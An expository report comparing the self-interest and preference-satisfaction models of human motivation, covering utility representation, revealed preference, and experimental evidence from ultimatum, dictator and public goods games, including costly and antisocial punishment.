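# Self-interest and preference satisfaction as models of human motivation: the anomalies, and what they mean for the objectives of learning systems

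## The two models and the terms they use

Economists and decision theorists have used two models of what moves people to act. In the narrower self-interest model, a person chooses whatever gives them the greatest material payoff, meaning money or goods. Economists call this imagined person *homo economicus*, or economic man. In the broader preference-satisfaction model, a person chooses what ranks highest in a consistent ordering of the options. That ordering may be about anything, including their own bank balance, their children's schooling, the ruin of a rival, or the survival of the giant panda. The two models make the same predictions about much buying and selling. They differ on acts in which a person gives something up for no material payoff.

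Suppose that several strangers can each put money into a common pot, which an experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. One man puts in nothing but still receives his share. A woman in the group can then give up one dollar of her own to have the experimenter take three dollars from him. She does so, even though she gets none of that money, the two will never meet again, and nobody will learn what she did.

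The self-interest model predicts that she would keep the dollar, so it is wrong about her. Her choice fits the preference-satisfaction model, because she ranks losing one dollar while the cheat loses three above both of them keeping their money, and she acts on that ranking. Only a conflict with her other choices would count against this broad model, which is why some critics complain that it could fit any behaviour.

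### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

This report uses "payoff" in the narrow sense defined in *Altruism and morality* (Hodgson, 2025), to mean a reward in a game with an explicit worth, such as a sum of money, that the players and the people analysing the game all know. How much a player values the outcome is separate and cannot be determined from the payoff.

A preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Logicians usually start from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. A person strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent when both hold. Two conditions turn a heap of such comparisons into a consistent ordering:

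- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. A person may be unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend, which is different from finding the two equally bad.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer sells her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the cycle can repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument works only if stamps and money combine into a single object of preference, and if she will always pay something for the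 next swap, however much she has already lost. Real people also violate transitivity in more harmless ways. Given a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker may be indifferent between every pair of neighbouring cups and still strongly prefer the first cup to the last.

When both conditions hold, a utility function u can represent the person's preferences by assigning a number to each option so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person strictly prefers A to B. A representation theorem proves that such a function exists, and for a finite list of options the proof is short. Let each option's score be the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B then, by transitivity, A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A scores no lower. If A is strictly better, A scores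 at least one point more, because A's count includes A and B's count does not. Completeness ensures that any two options can be compared, so a higher score always indicates a strict preference. Conversely, any ranking that follows a list of numbers is complete and transitive.

With infinitely many options, the two conditions may not guarantee that a utility function exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* gives the standard exception, which comes from the economist Gérard Debreu. A person ranks options by the amount of one good and considers a second good only to break ties. If both goods vary continuously, no ordinary utility function represents that ordering. Each amount of the first good would need its own stretch of the number line for ranking amounts of the second, and the line does not hold that many separate stretches. Economists usually add a continuity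 condition to exclude such cases.

The numbers show only the order of a person's preferences. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three options just as well as 1, 50 and 1,000, so it makes no sense to ask on this basis whether a person likes the top option twice as much as the next. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, made the numbers more informative by including preferences between lotteries. Suppose a person is indifferent between B for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble between A and C. Then B can be placed halfway between A and C on the scale, and differences in utility become meaningful, although the zero and the unit remain arbitrary. This requires further conditions on how people rank gambles.

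Neither version's proof depends on what the options are or why the person ranks them as they do. Let m be the woman's money and c the cheat's. If she cared only about money for herself, u = m would represent her preferences. One function that fits what she did is u = m − c/2. The fine costs her 1 and takes 3 from him, which raises u by half a point. The theorem allows both functions, and neither describes a quantity that she is pursuing. Herbert Gintis, an economist who defended the broad model, wrote with Dirk Helbing that it does not suggest people are "trying" to maximise utility or anything else. Hodgson quotes this concession against them.

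### Three claims inside economic man

*Homo economicus* combines three claims about people: that their preferences are consistent, that they are good at finding the option that best serves those preferences, and that they care only about their own material payoff. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

The stamp collector wants only stamps and money for herself and makes each trade correctly according to her preferences, but those preferences are circular. A saver who wants only to be rich may misjudge compound interest and pick the worse account, and such errors, however common, are no evidence about what he wants. The woman who fined the cheat may rank outcomes consistently and calculate exactly what the fine costs her, but she cares about something besides her own money. Refused offers in bargaining, fines for cheats and votes in large elections bear mainly on the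 claim that people care only about their own material gain, and would do so even if everyone had consistent preferences and made no errors in arithmetic.

The self-interest model is therefore a special case of the preference-satisfaction model that specifies what people prefer. It rules out more behavior, so it is easier to refute. If a person deliberately gives up money for no material return even once, the self-interest model does not always fit that person, whereas the preference-satisfaction model fits until the person's choices conflict with one another.

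"Self-interest" also has a looser meaning, which causes some of the trouble in this literature. According to Hodgson, Gintis called a charitable gift other-regarding but allowed that it might also be self-interested if the giver enjoys the "warm glow" of having helped. In this sense, a person can give away everything they own and still be self-interested. The self-interest model makes a stricter claim, about money and goods, and this is the claim that experiments can test.

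### From Mill to Samuelson

The narrow model began as a deliberate simplification. John Stuart Mill, in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), wrote that political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth". He let in two other motives, dislike of work and the wish to enjoy costly things now, because they constantly hinder the pursuit of wealth. He added that no economist was ever "so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He reasoned that when several causes act together, a scientist has to learn the law of each separately before combining them, as astronomers did with the forces that keep a planet in orbit. Mill compared economic man to the geometer's line, which has length and no breadth. He also confined the method to parts of life where wealth is the acknowledged aim, and expected economists to correct the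 result wherever other motives interfered. The case of the woman and her dollar is therefore no objection to his model, since people don't fine strangers to gain wealth.

In the best-known sentence of *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth dropped most of this caution and wrote that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self ...". The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* recounts that Sen took this sentence as the clear statement of the narrow theory when he argued that people also act on principle against their own welfare. Edgeworth's idea of self-interest differed somewhat from Mill's. It concerned pleasure, which he hoped to treat mathematically much as physicists treat energy, and money mattered only as a means to pleasure. He did not think the principle described everyone, and on the same page he allowed that a real person may be neither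 a pure egoist nor a pure utilitarian, and that in such a person's calculations the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". Later economists included that fraction in their utility functions.

Philip Wicksteed raised a different objection in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), denying that even ordinary business rests on selfishness. A housewife buying potatoes at the market is thinking of her family, just as she is when she serves them at table. The apostle Paul made tents in Corinth so as not to burden the churches. Trustees with no personal stake in an estate will often drive harder bargains than they would for themselves, because the money is not theirs to be generous with. Wicksteed concluded that the defining feature of a business dealing is "non-tuism" (from the Latin *tu*, "you"), meaning that each party leaves the other's interests out of account but may be acting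 for anyone else.

In a modern example from Martin (2026), *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules*, a shopper buying cans for a food bank pays the marked price of 99 cents and does not round it up to a dollar for the shop's benefit. The purchase is non-tuistic even though its purpose is charitable. Standard models of supply and demand require only non-tuism, so they can predict prices well in a market full of altruists, and their success there is poor evidence that people are selfish. But assuming non-tuism instead of selfishness does not reconcile economic man with the experimental results. As Martin observes, people who give money to their partner in a laboratory game depart from non-tuism as well as from selfishness, because they are treating that particular partner as someone who matters. The woman who fined the cheat also departed from non-tuism, because she was acting with him in mind,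 though to punish him.

After Wicksteed widened the range of motives, the next generation of economists tried to do without them. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should settle for rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Paul Samuelson went further in a 1938 paper on consumer choice. He wrote that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behaviour only in a circular sense, and he proposed to start again from what people choose.

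The result was the theory of revealed preference. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes it as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. Choices can then fail a test of consistency called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who chooses X when Y is available must not choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both.

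In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. These choices violate the weak axiom, even though she is only being polite. An observer can make them consistent by describing the option she declined as "taking the last piece of fruit", but that description relies on knowledge of manners that her choices alone do not supply.

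Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson is wrongly remembered as a young behaviourist who wanted to abolish utility, and that from about the middle of 1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which only ranks options. Most economists did not adopt the proposal to abolish utility in any case. They now use revealed preference mainly to check whether observed choices are consistent enough to fit a preference ordering, and to construct that ordering.

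### Games as tests of motive

A kind act in daily life is weak evidence against the self-interest model, because kindness often benefits the person who is kind. A shopkeeper who gives honest change may want the customer to come back. Experimenters therefore use one-shot anonymous games, in which strangers interact once without learning who the others are, so that neither reputation nor the hope of a returned favor can affect their choices. They use two ideas from game theory to work out what a selfish player would do in such a game.

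A strategy is dominant when it leaves a player better off than any alternative, whatever the others do. Suppose two strangers have $10 each. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep the money or pass it to the other person. The experimenter doubles any money that is passed. If the other person keeps, a player ends with $10 by keeping and nothing by passing. If the other person passes, she ends with $30 by keeping and $20 by passing. Keeping is therefore dominant for anyone who wants only money, and two such players end with $10 each, though they would have had $20 each if both had passed.

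A player's dominant strategy can change with what she wants, even when the material payoffs stay the same. Passing costs her $10 and gives the other person $20. If she values a stranger's dollar at Edgeworth's fraction *f* of her own, passing is the dominant strategy whenever 20*f* exceeds 10, which means any *f* above one half. A dominant strategy in money is therefore a prediction only about selfish people.

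Other games have turns, and analysts solve these by backward induction. They start from the last decision, work out what a player with given aims would do there, take that choice as fixed, and move back to the decision before it. In the game with the common pot, the woman decides last. If she wants only money, she will not spend a dollar to fine the man. He can foresee this, so the threat of a fine does not affect his choice, and if each dollar he puts in returns him less than a dollar, he puts in nothing. Game theorists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, each player's plan is the best available given the others' plans.

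The prediction about the man assumes both that he is greedy and that he believes the woman is greedy. If he does pay in, he may be generous, or he may be entirely selfish and afraid of meeting someone like her. Her decision is clearer evidence because nobody moves after her, so she can't have spent the dollar in the hope of earning more from someone's reaction. Unless she misunderstood the rules, she wanted something other than money.

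## Refused offers and unforced gifts in bargaining experiments

In the ultimatum game, two strangers bargain once over a sum of money. The proposer offers part of the sum to the responder, who knows the total. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the responder cannot refuse, so the proposer, called the dictator, alone decides how much to give.

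### What selfish players would do

Suppose the sum is $10 and offers come in whole dollars. Backward induction starts with the responder. If he wants only money, he accepts any offer above zero, because refusing would leave him with nothing. He may accept or refuse an offer of zero, since he gets nothing either way. If the proposer also wants only money, and is sure that the responder does, she makes the smallest offer she expects him to accept. She offers zero if she expects him to accept it and $1 if she doesn't, so the game has two subgame-perfect equilibria. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, used a sum of 1,000 points and offers in steps of 5, so a selfish proposer facing a selfish responder would have kept at least 995.

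This prediction depends on ruling out empty threats. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division can be an equilibrium in the weaker sense that neither player gains by changing plans alone. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under $5. The proposer's best answer is to offer $5, so the responder never has to carry out the threat. Subgame perfection excludes this case because a responder who wants only money would accept $2 if the proposer actually offered it.

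In the dictator game, only the dictator makes a decision. Every dollar she gives away is a dollar lost, so a selfish dictator gives nothing, whatever she believes about the other person.

### What people do

Werner Güth began preparing the first ultimatum experiment in 1977, and he and two students published the results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982). According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, 21 proposers divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. The most common offer was half, made by seven proposers, and the average was 37%. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

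Experimenters have run the ultimatum game thousands of times. Güth and Kocher report that average offers in the standard version are between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders almost always accept them. Responders refuse offers of 20% about half the time in the student experiments summarised in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005). *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) puts the responder's average share at roughly 40% and the average gift in the dictator game at around 20%. Usually, more than 60% of dictators give something, though the most common gift among students is zero.

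### Why a refusal counts for more than an offer

A selfish proposer who knows how often responders refuse low offers will make an offer that looks fair. Henrich and colleagues describe a proposer who thinks that an offer of 40% is sure to be accepted and that an offer of 10% has a two-thirds chance. The larger offer leaves her 60% of the sum for certain. The smaller one leaves her 90% two times in three, which averages 60%. If she thinks the smaller offer is even slightly less likely to be accepted, she does better by offering 40%. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often real responders refuse, the offer that earns a proposer the most is either about 40% or an equal split.

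Proposers offer less when a refusal cannot hurt them. As dictators, whose offers cannot be refused, they give away about half as much as they do when the other player can refuse. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick removed the threat differently in what they called the impunity game, where the responder could turn down his own share but the proposer kept hers regardless. Falk reports that in the last five rounds every proposer made the offer that the self-interest model predicts.

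That explanation does not fit the responder who turns down $2 out of $10, because he moves last, like the woman who fined the cheat. Güth and Kocher add that he cannot be trying to enlarge the total, as someone who pays into a common pot might be, because his refusal destroys the whole sum. They also reject the idea that refusals are slips. If people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, they will refuse small offers more often than large ones, but that does not explain why they so often refuse unfair offers of a substantial amount. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports that responders interviewed after refusing typically say they had aims other than money, not that they made an error.

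A responder who refuses an offer may be angry at the proposer, dislike having less than her, or hold a principle about how to divide windfalls, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Acceptance is poor evidence of selfishness, because a responder may resent an offer and still need the money.

### When refusing is expensive

Refusing $2 costs a subject little, so experimenters have tried larger sums. Early results suggested the size of the sum made little difference. Lisa Cameron's Indonesian subjects divided sums of up to about $100, a seventh of the country's yearly income per head at the time, and refused offers about as often as with small sums.

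Slonim and Roth suspected that such studies were too small to detect an effect of stakes on refusals. They ran the game in Slovakia with sums worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages, and each person played ten rounds against different opponents. They found no significant difference between the stakes in the first round. Over all ten rounds, responders refused 17.1% of offers at the lowest stakes, 12.1% at the middle level and 8.8% at the highest. For offers of less than half the sum, the refusal rate was about 26% at the lowest stakes and about 14% at the highest. Proposers in the games with higher stakes learned to offer less.

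In 2005, Henrich and colleagues wrote that concerns about stakes had "largely been put to rest". Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues reopened the question in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), using a design that drew out many low offers. They worked in Indian villages and varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000, up to about a year's income, according to the blog outline *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). Refusals nearly disappeared at the highest stakes.

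This is what we would expect if people want both money and fair treatment. If refusing an insulting offer is worth $15 to a responder, he will refuse $2 out of $10 but accept $2,000 out of $10,000. The self-interest model is nearly right about the high-stakes game but wrong about the low-stakes one, and it cannot explain why people would accept a share in one that they refuse in the other. But the result also limits what we can infer from refusals, since a student's willingness to give up $2 does not show that he would give up two months' pay.

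### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all the early subjects were university students, and students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo behaved much alike. Henrich and colleagues (2001) tested whether people other than students also behave alike. Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. The players were mostly anonymous to each other, and the sum they divided was worth a day or two's wages.

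Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Refusals varied more. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. Machiguenga responders refused one of 21 offers. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 24% of all offers and 43% of those for 20% or less. Henrich and colleagues reported in 2005 that the self-interest model correctly described responders in about half the societies, but that proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of them.

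The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half the money about as often as offers of less than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in a subordinate position and commits him to repay whenever the giver chooses. The researchers think that players carried this wariness into the game, even though no giver there could have called in the debt. They also think that the Aché of Paraguay, who made nearly equal offers and refused none, brought a sharing custom into the game. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp, often claiming to have found nothing, and others discover it and share it out.

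Average offers were higher in groups that relied more on buying and selling, and in groups that gained more from working with people outside the family. Together, these two features accounted for 68% of the variation between groups. Lamalera, where a dozen or more men crew each whaling canoe, ranks high on both. Sex, age and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered. The 68% figure is based on fewer than twenty groups, which the researchers themselves ranked from their fieldwork, and it does not establish that trade makes people share. Procedures also varied. In Lamalera, players divided cigarettes, and responders faced offers that the experimenter had made up. This is unlikely to explain the whole spread, though, because one researcher used the same protocol with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and recorded average offers of 26%, 34% and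 48%.

The study also illustrates how hard it is to infer motives from offers. In every society where the researchers could estimate the most profitable offer, the average offer was at least slightly higher. Ordinary risk aversion could not explain the gap. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, where that explanation required the least risk aversion, people would have had to value an even chance of winning $9 at about four cents. But the researchers could explain the offers in most of these groups by assuming that proposers were unsure how often responders refuse and expected the worst.

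Dictator gifts avoid that difficulty. Researchers ran the dictator game in three of the societies, and the average gift was 20% of the money among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 32% among the Tsimane. Every Tsimane dictator gave something. The Tsimane's acceptances fit the self-interest model best, yet they gave away about a third of the money when nothing obliged them to.

### Dictators who may also take

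The experiments most damaging to the dictator game changed only the dictators' options. In Nicholas Bardsley's version, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and fewer of them gave. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) extended the idea with students in Maryland. Each dictator had $10 and each recipient had $5. Some dictators could only give, and others could also take some or all of the recipient's money. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

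| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

This is awkward for both the self-interest model and its critics. A dictator who gives $1 when she could give nothing, but gives nothing once she may also take, violates the weak axiom of revealed preference in the same way as Erna with her apple. A dictator who goes from giving $1 to taking $5 does not violate it, since she could not take before, but her ranking of the options is strange. List argues that neither change should occur if people simply dislike unequal outcomes, as the best-known formulas assume. He put different people in each version, so we cannot tell from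 his figures which change any individual would have made.

List's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that people infer from the options what others expect of them. Giving nothing is the greediest choice in the ordinary game. When taking is also allowed, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice, so a dictator can keep her $10 without looking selfish to the experimenter or to herself. Her choices across the two games may then be consistent, if the option she rejects is described as "being as greedy as the rules allow".

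Later experiments support this reading. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *Give and take in dictator games*, found the same effect among adults from Denmark's general population, even when it was clear who was entitled to the money. In the newest replication, Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, paired Czech students who had €15 with recipients who had €5. The share of dictators who gave fell from 64% to 42% when they could also take up to €3. With that option, dictators thought recipients expected to lose about 70 cents rather than receive about €1. When recipients had chosen to enter the game, giving fell only from 50% to 43%, but with fewer than 40 dictators in each version, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

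Gifts are thus a poor measure of how generous a person is in general. But they are still evidence against the self-interest model, which predicts that everyone who can take the maximum will do so. When the money was earned, 34 of List's 47 dictators took nothing from a stranger who could not retaliate. In the Czech games with passive recipients, the share of dictators who chose the most selfish option was similar whether they could only give (36%) or could also take (32%), though the option to take changed what the others did.

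### Watched subjects and real markets

Dictators may also give because the experimenter is watching. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith ran a dictator game in which subjects knew the experimenter could not see their individual decisions. Falk reports that about 70% gave nothing and almost nobody gave more than 30% of the money. He asks whether such elaborate secrecy has an effect of its own, and subjects may well take it as a sign that they are expected to keep the money. Even so, the result implies that a good part of ordinary dictator giving comes from concern for appearances. Secrecy matters less in the ultimatum game, where offers stayed close to their usual level when Bolton and Zwick hid decisions from the experimenter.

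A broader complaint is that people in laboratories do not behave as they would in markets. List observes that students who send cash to anonymous strangers in experiments rarely do so anywhere else. In the laboratory, someone in authority has just given them money and asked whether they want to share it. Outside the laboratory, people have usually earned what they hold, and they often face competitors. Both conditions make splits less equal. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz had players bid for the two roles in the ultimatum game, equal splits nearly vanished and responders got about a third. When several responders compete for one offer, they accept very unequal terms.

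Fehr and Charness reply that evidence from workplaces and politics now agrees with evidence from the laboratory, citing employees' resistance to wage cuts and the damage that unequal pay does to morale. They conclude that a large majority of people have some social preference and that a minority are purely self-interested. This evidence counters the claim that unselfish motives exist only in experiments, but it does not justify applying a figure such as 20% from a dictator game to a shop or a tax office.

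These objections weaken the evidence from gifts more than the evidence from refusals, since a responder who wants only money has no reason to turn it down, whoever is watching and whatever other options the proposer had. But the offer a person finds insulting depends partly on how the proposer got that role, so refusals are not a fixed measure of a taste for fairness. When Hoffman and her colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever did better in a quiz, proposers offered less and responders accepted smaller offers.

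## Paying to punish free riders

A responder who refuses a low offer is reacting to how someone has treated him. The public goods game, which is the game with the common pot played for several rounds and with exact numbers, tests whether people will also pay to punish someone who has taken advantage of a group.

### Why keeping everything pays

Four people each receive 20 units of money. Without knowing what the others will do, each decides how many to put into a shared project. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 units to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. If a player contributes *g* and the whole group contributes *G*, she earns 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

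A unit is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 0.4 to a player who contributes it. Each contribution therefore loses her 0.6 per unit, whatever the others do, so keeping everything is her dominant strategy in monetary terms. But each contributed unit earns the group 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20. If everybody contributes everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. A player who keeps his 20 while the other three contribute everything, called a free rider, does best of all, ending with 20 + 24 = 44 while the others end with 24 each.

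In a second stage, the players see what everyone contributed and can fine one another. Each unit a player spends takes three from the person she fines, and nobody receives the money. Suppose the three contributors each spend 2 units on fining the free rider. He loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing, so a player who expects these fines does better to contribute.

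But the contributors end with 22 units each instead of 24. A contributor who wants only money will keep her 2 units and hope that the other two do the fining, and they will reason the same way. Price et al. (2002) point out that punishment is therefore itself a public good. People who contribute but leave the fining to others are called second-order free riders.

As with the common pot, backward induction predicts that selfish players will neither fine nor contribute, even if they play the game ten times and know when it ends. Nothing they do in round nine can affect what they do in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

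### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction on 112 students from fields other than economics. The contribution stage was the same as above, but punishment had a different price. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 unit, and ten points cost 30.

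Some students stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds. The others joined a new random group each round, drawn from everyone in the session. All played ten rounds with fines and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Even in the groups that stayed together, nobody could build a reputation, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a new random order every round.

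| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines possible | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round without fines, 75% of the students in changing groups and 53% of those in lasting groups contributed nothing. In the last round with fines, 82.5% of those in lasting groups contributed all 20 units. Contributions jumped as soon as fines became possible, before anyone had paid to impose one, and fell as soon as fines were removed. Many players evidently expected to be fined if they contributed too little, which gave even selfish players a reason to contribute.

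The second stage tested those expectations and provided the evidence about motives. Players fined low contributors, and took more from those who fell further below the others' average. In the lasting groups, a player who contributed at least 14 units less than the others' average received 6.8 points, which cost him about two thirds of his earnings for the round. Players above the average received few points, regardless of how far above it they were. After being fined, 89% of low contributors in the lasting groups and 78% in the changing groups gave more in the next round. Across all the cases in the lasting groups, including those where the player did not give more, contributions rose by an average of 4.6 units.

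A selfish player might pay to fine a free rider, hoping to benefit if they met again and the free rider contributed more. With random groups drawn from 24 people, the chance of meeting again was small but not zero. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran further sessions in which no two players met twice and everyone knew it. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the randomly changing groups, and the pattern of fines was very similar. People also paid for fines in the final round, when nobody could gain from future cooperation.

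In 2002 the same researchers published a larger experiment, with 240 students, in which each unit a student spent on a fine took three from the student fined, and no two players met twice. Over six rounds with fines, 84% of the students fined someone at least once and 34% more than five times. About three quarters of the fines went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, reports that without fines, average contributions began at a little over half of the endowment and fell over the rounds, while with fines they began close to 60% and rose.

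Fehr and Gächter think that anger drives the fining. They asked 33 students who had not played to imagine contributing 16 units in a group where two others gave 14 and 18 and the fourth gave 2. The students then imagined meeting the fourth member by accident and rated their anger on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.7, but it was 3.8 when the three contributors had given only 3, 5 and 7 units. Students who imagined being the free rider expected the others to be angrier than this, with average ratings of 6.3 in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

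Anger, like fines, rises with the gap between the free rider's contribution and everyone else's. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the ratings came from people who imagined a scene and never had to decide whether imposing a fine was worth the cost.

### Observers with nothing at stake

Everyone in a public goods game loses money to a free rider, so a fine might be retaliation. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher removed that motive by adding an observer to the dictator game, in experiments published in 2004. Fehr and Charness count these experiments among the standard evidence for social preferences. The dictator had 100 points and could transfer up to 50 to a recipient who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them on fining the dictator. Each point spent again took three from the person fined.

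About 60% of the 22 observers paid to fine a dictator who gave less than half. When the dictator gave nothing, observers spent an average of 14 points, which cost the dictator 42. That still left the dictator with 58 points on average, more than the 50 she would have kept by sharing equally. Observers had to decide in advance how much to spend for each gift the dictator might make, so they were not reacting on impulse to an actual gift.

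In a second experiment, two players could each keep 10 points or pass them to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points passed. Of 24 observers, 46% fined a player who kept his points when his partner had passed, but only 21% fined players who had both kept theirs. Most of the observers who imposed fines seem to have objected to exploitation rather than to keeping points in itself. A dislike of having less than the dictator may still explain some of the fines in the first experiment.

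People who had a stake in the matter fined more heavily. Players who could fine their own partner for keeping his points spent 8.4 points on average, whereas outsiders spent 3.1 on a player who had exploited someone else. Each point spent took three from the player being fined, so he lost about 25 points in the first case and 9 in the second. Keeping his points gained him 10, so he lost overall if his partner could fine him but still came out slightly ahead if only a single outsider could.

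### Fines for people who contributed

The early experiments took place mostly in the United States and Western Europe, where players mainly fined free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from 1,120 undergraduates who played the game in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each unit a player spent on a fine took three from the person fined. Some players fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, a behavior known as antisocial punishment. In some cities, these fines were as harsh as those on free riders.

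| City | Average contribution without fines | Average contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Antisocial punishment was strongest in Muscat and Athens and weakest in Boston. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Someone who expects to be fined for giving generously has less reason to give, and low contributors in these cities responded less to being fined.

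Revenge accounts for part of the punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. In the data as a whole, the more a player had lost to fines in one round, the more he spent in the next on fining such people. He did not know who had fined him, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives. A player may want to finish ahead of everyone, resent people whose generosity makes him look bad, or be trying to push an equal contributor to give more, which is the only one of these motives that could help the group.

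Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations across 16 pools of students, one from each city, so they do not establish that weak courts make people vengeful. Groups also played together for ten rounds, so a player could sometimes hope to gain by fining another player.

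The self-interest model does not explain why people pay to fine either free riders or contributors when they have nothing to gain later. The preference-satisfaction model accommodates both, because a person can consistently prefer someone else's loss to keeping her own money, whether that person is a free rider or a contributor. But someone who is willing to pay for a penalty is not necessarily public-spirited, which matters for any system meant to give people what they want.

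### When fines cost more than they bring in

Even a fine on a free rider initially lowers the group's total. In the game above, each unit spent on a fine subtracts 4 from that total, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each extra unit of contribution adds 0.6. The group therefore breaks even only if each unit spent on fines brings in nearly seven extra units of contribution from someone, either in that round because people fear being fined or in later rounds because free riders reform.

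In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned roughly 40% less with fines than without them. By the last round, fines raised earnings by about 20% in groups that kept the same members and about 10% in groups whose members changed, because players were contributing more and fining less. In the 2002 experiment, according to Sigmund, average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines.

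These results come from only a few versions of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and the price of fines. It compared games that were identical except for the option to punish, across 360 sets of conditions and 7,100 online participants. In the first wave, the option raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. A second wave with new conditions found a smaller drop in welfare, from 0.72 to 0.68, which was just short of statistically significant.

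The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment cut welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of conditions and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. The best single predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to each other. Other features mattered in combination. For example, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether players could communicate. These participants also contributed far more without fines than Fehr and Gächter's students had, which left less room for fines to improve the outcome.

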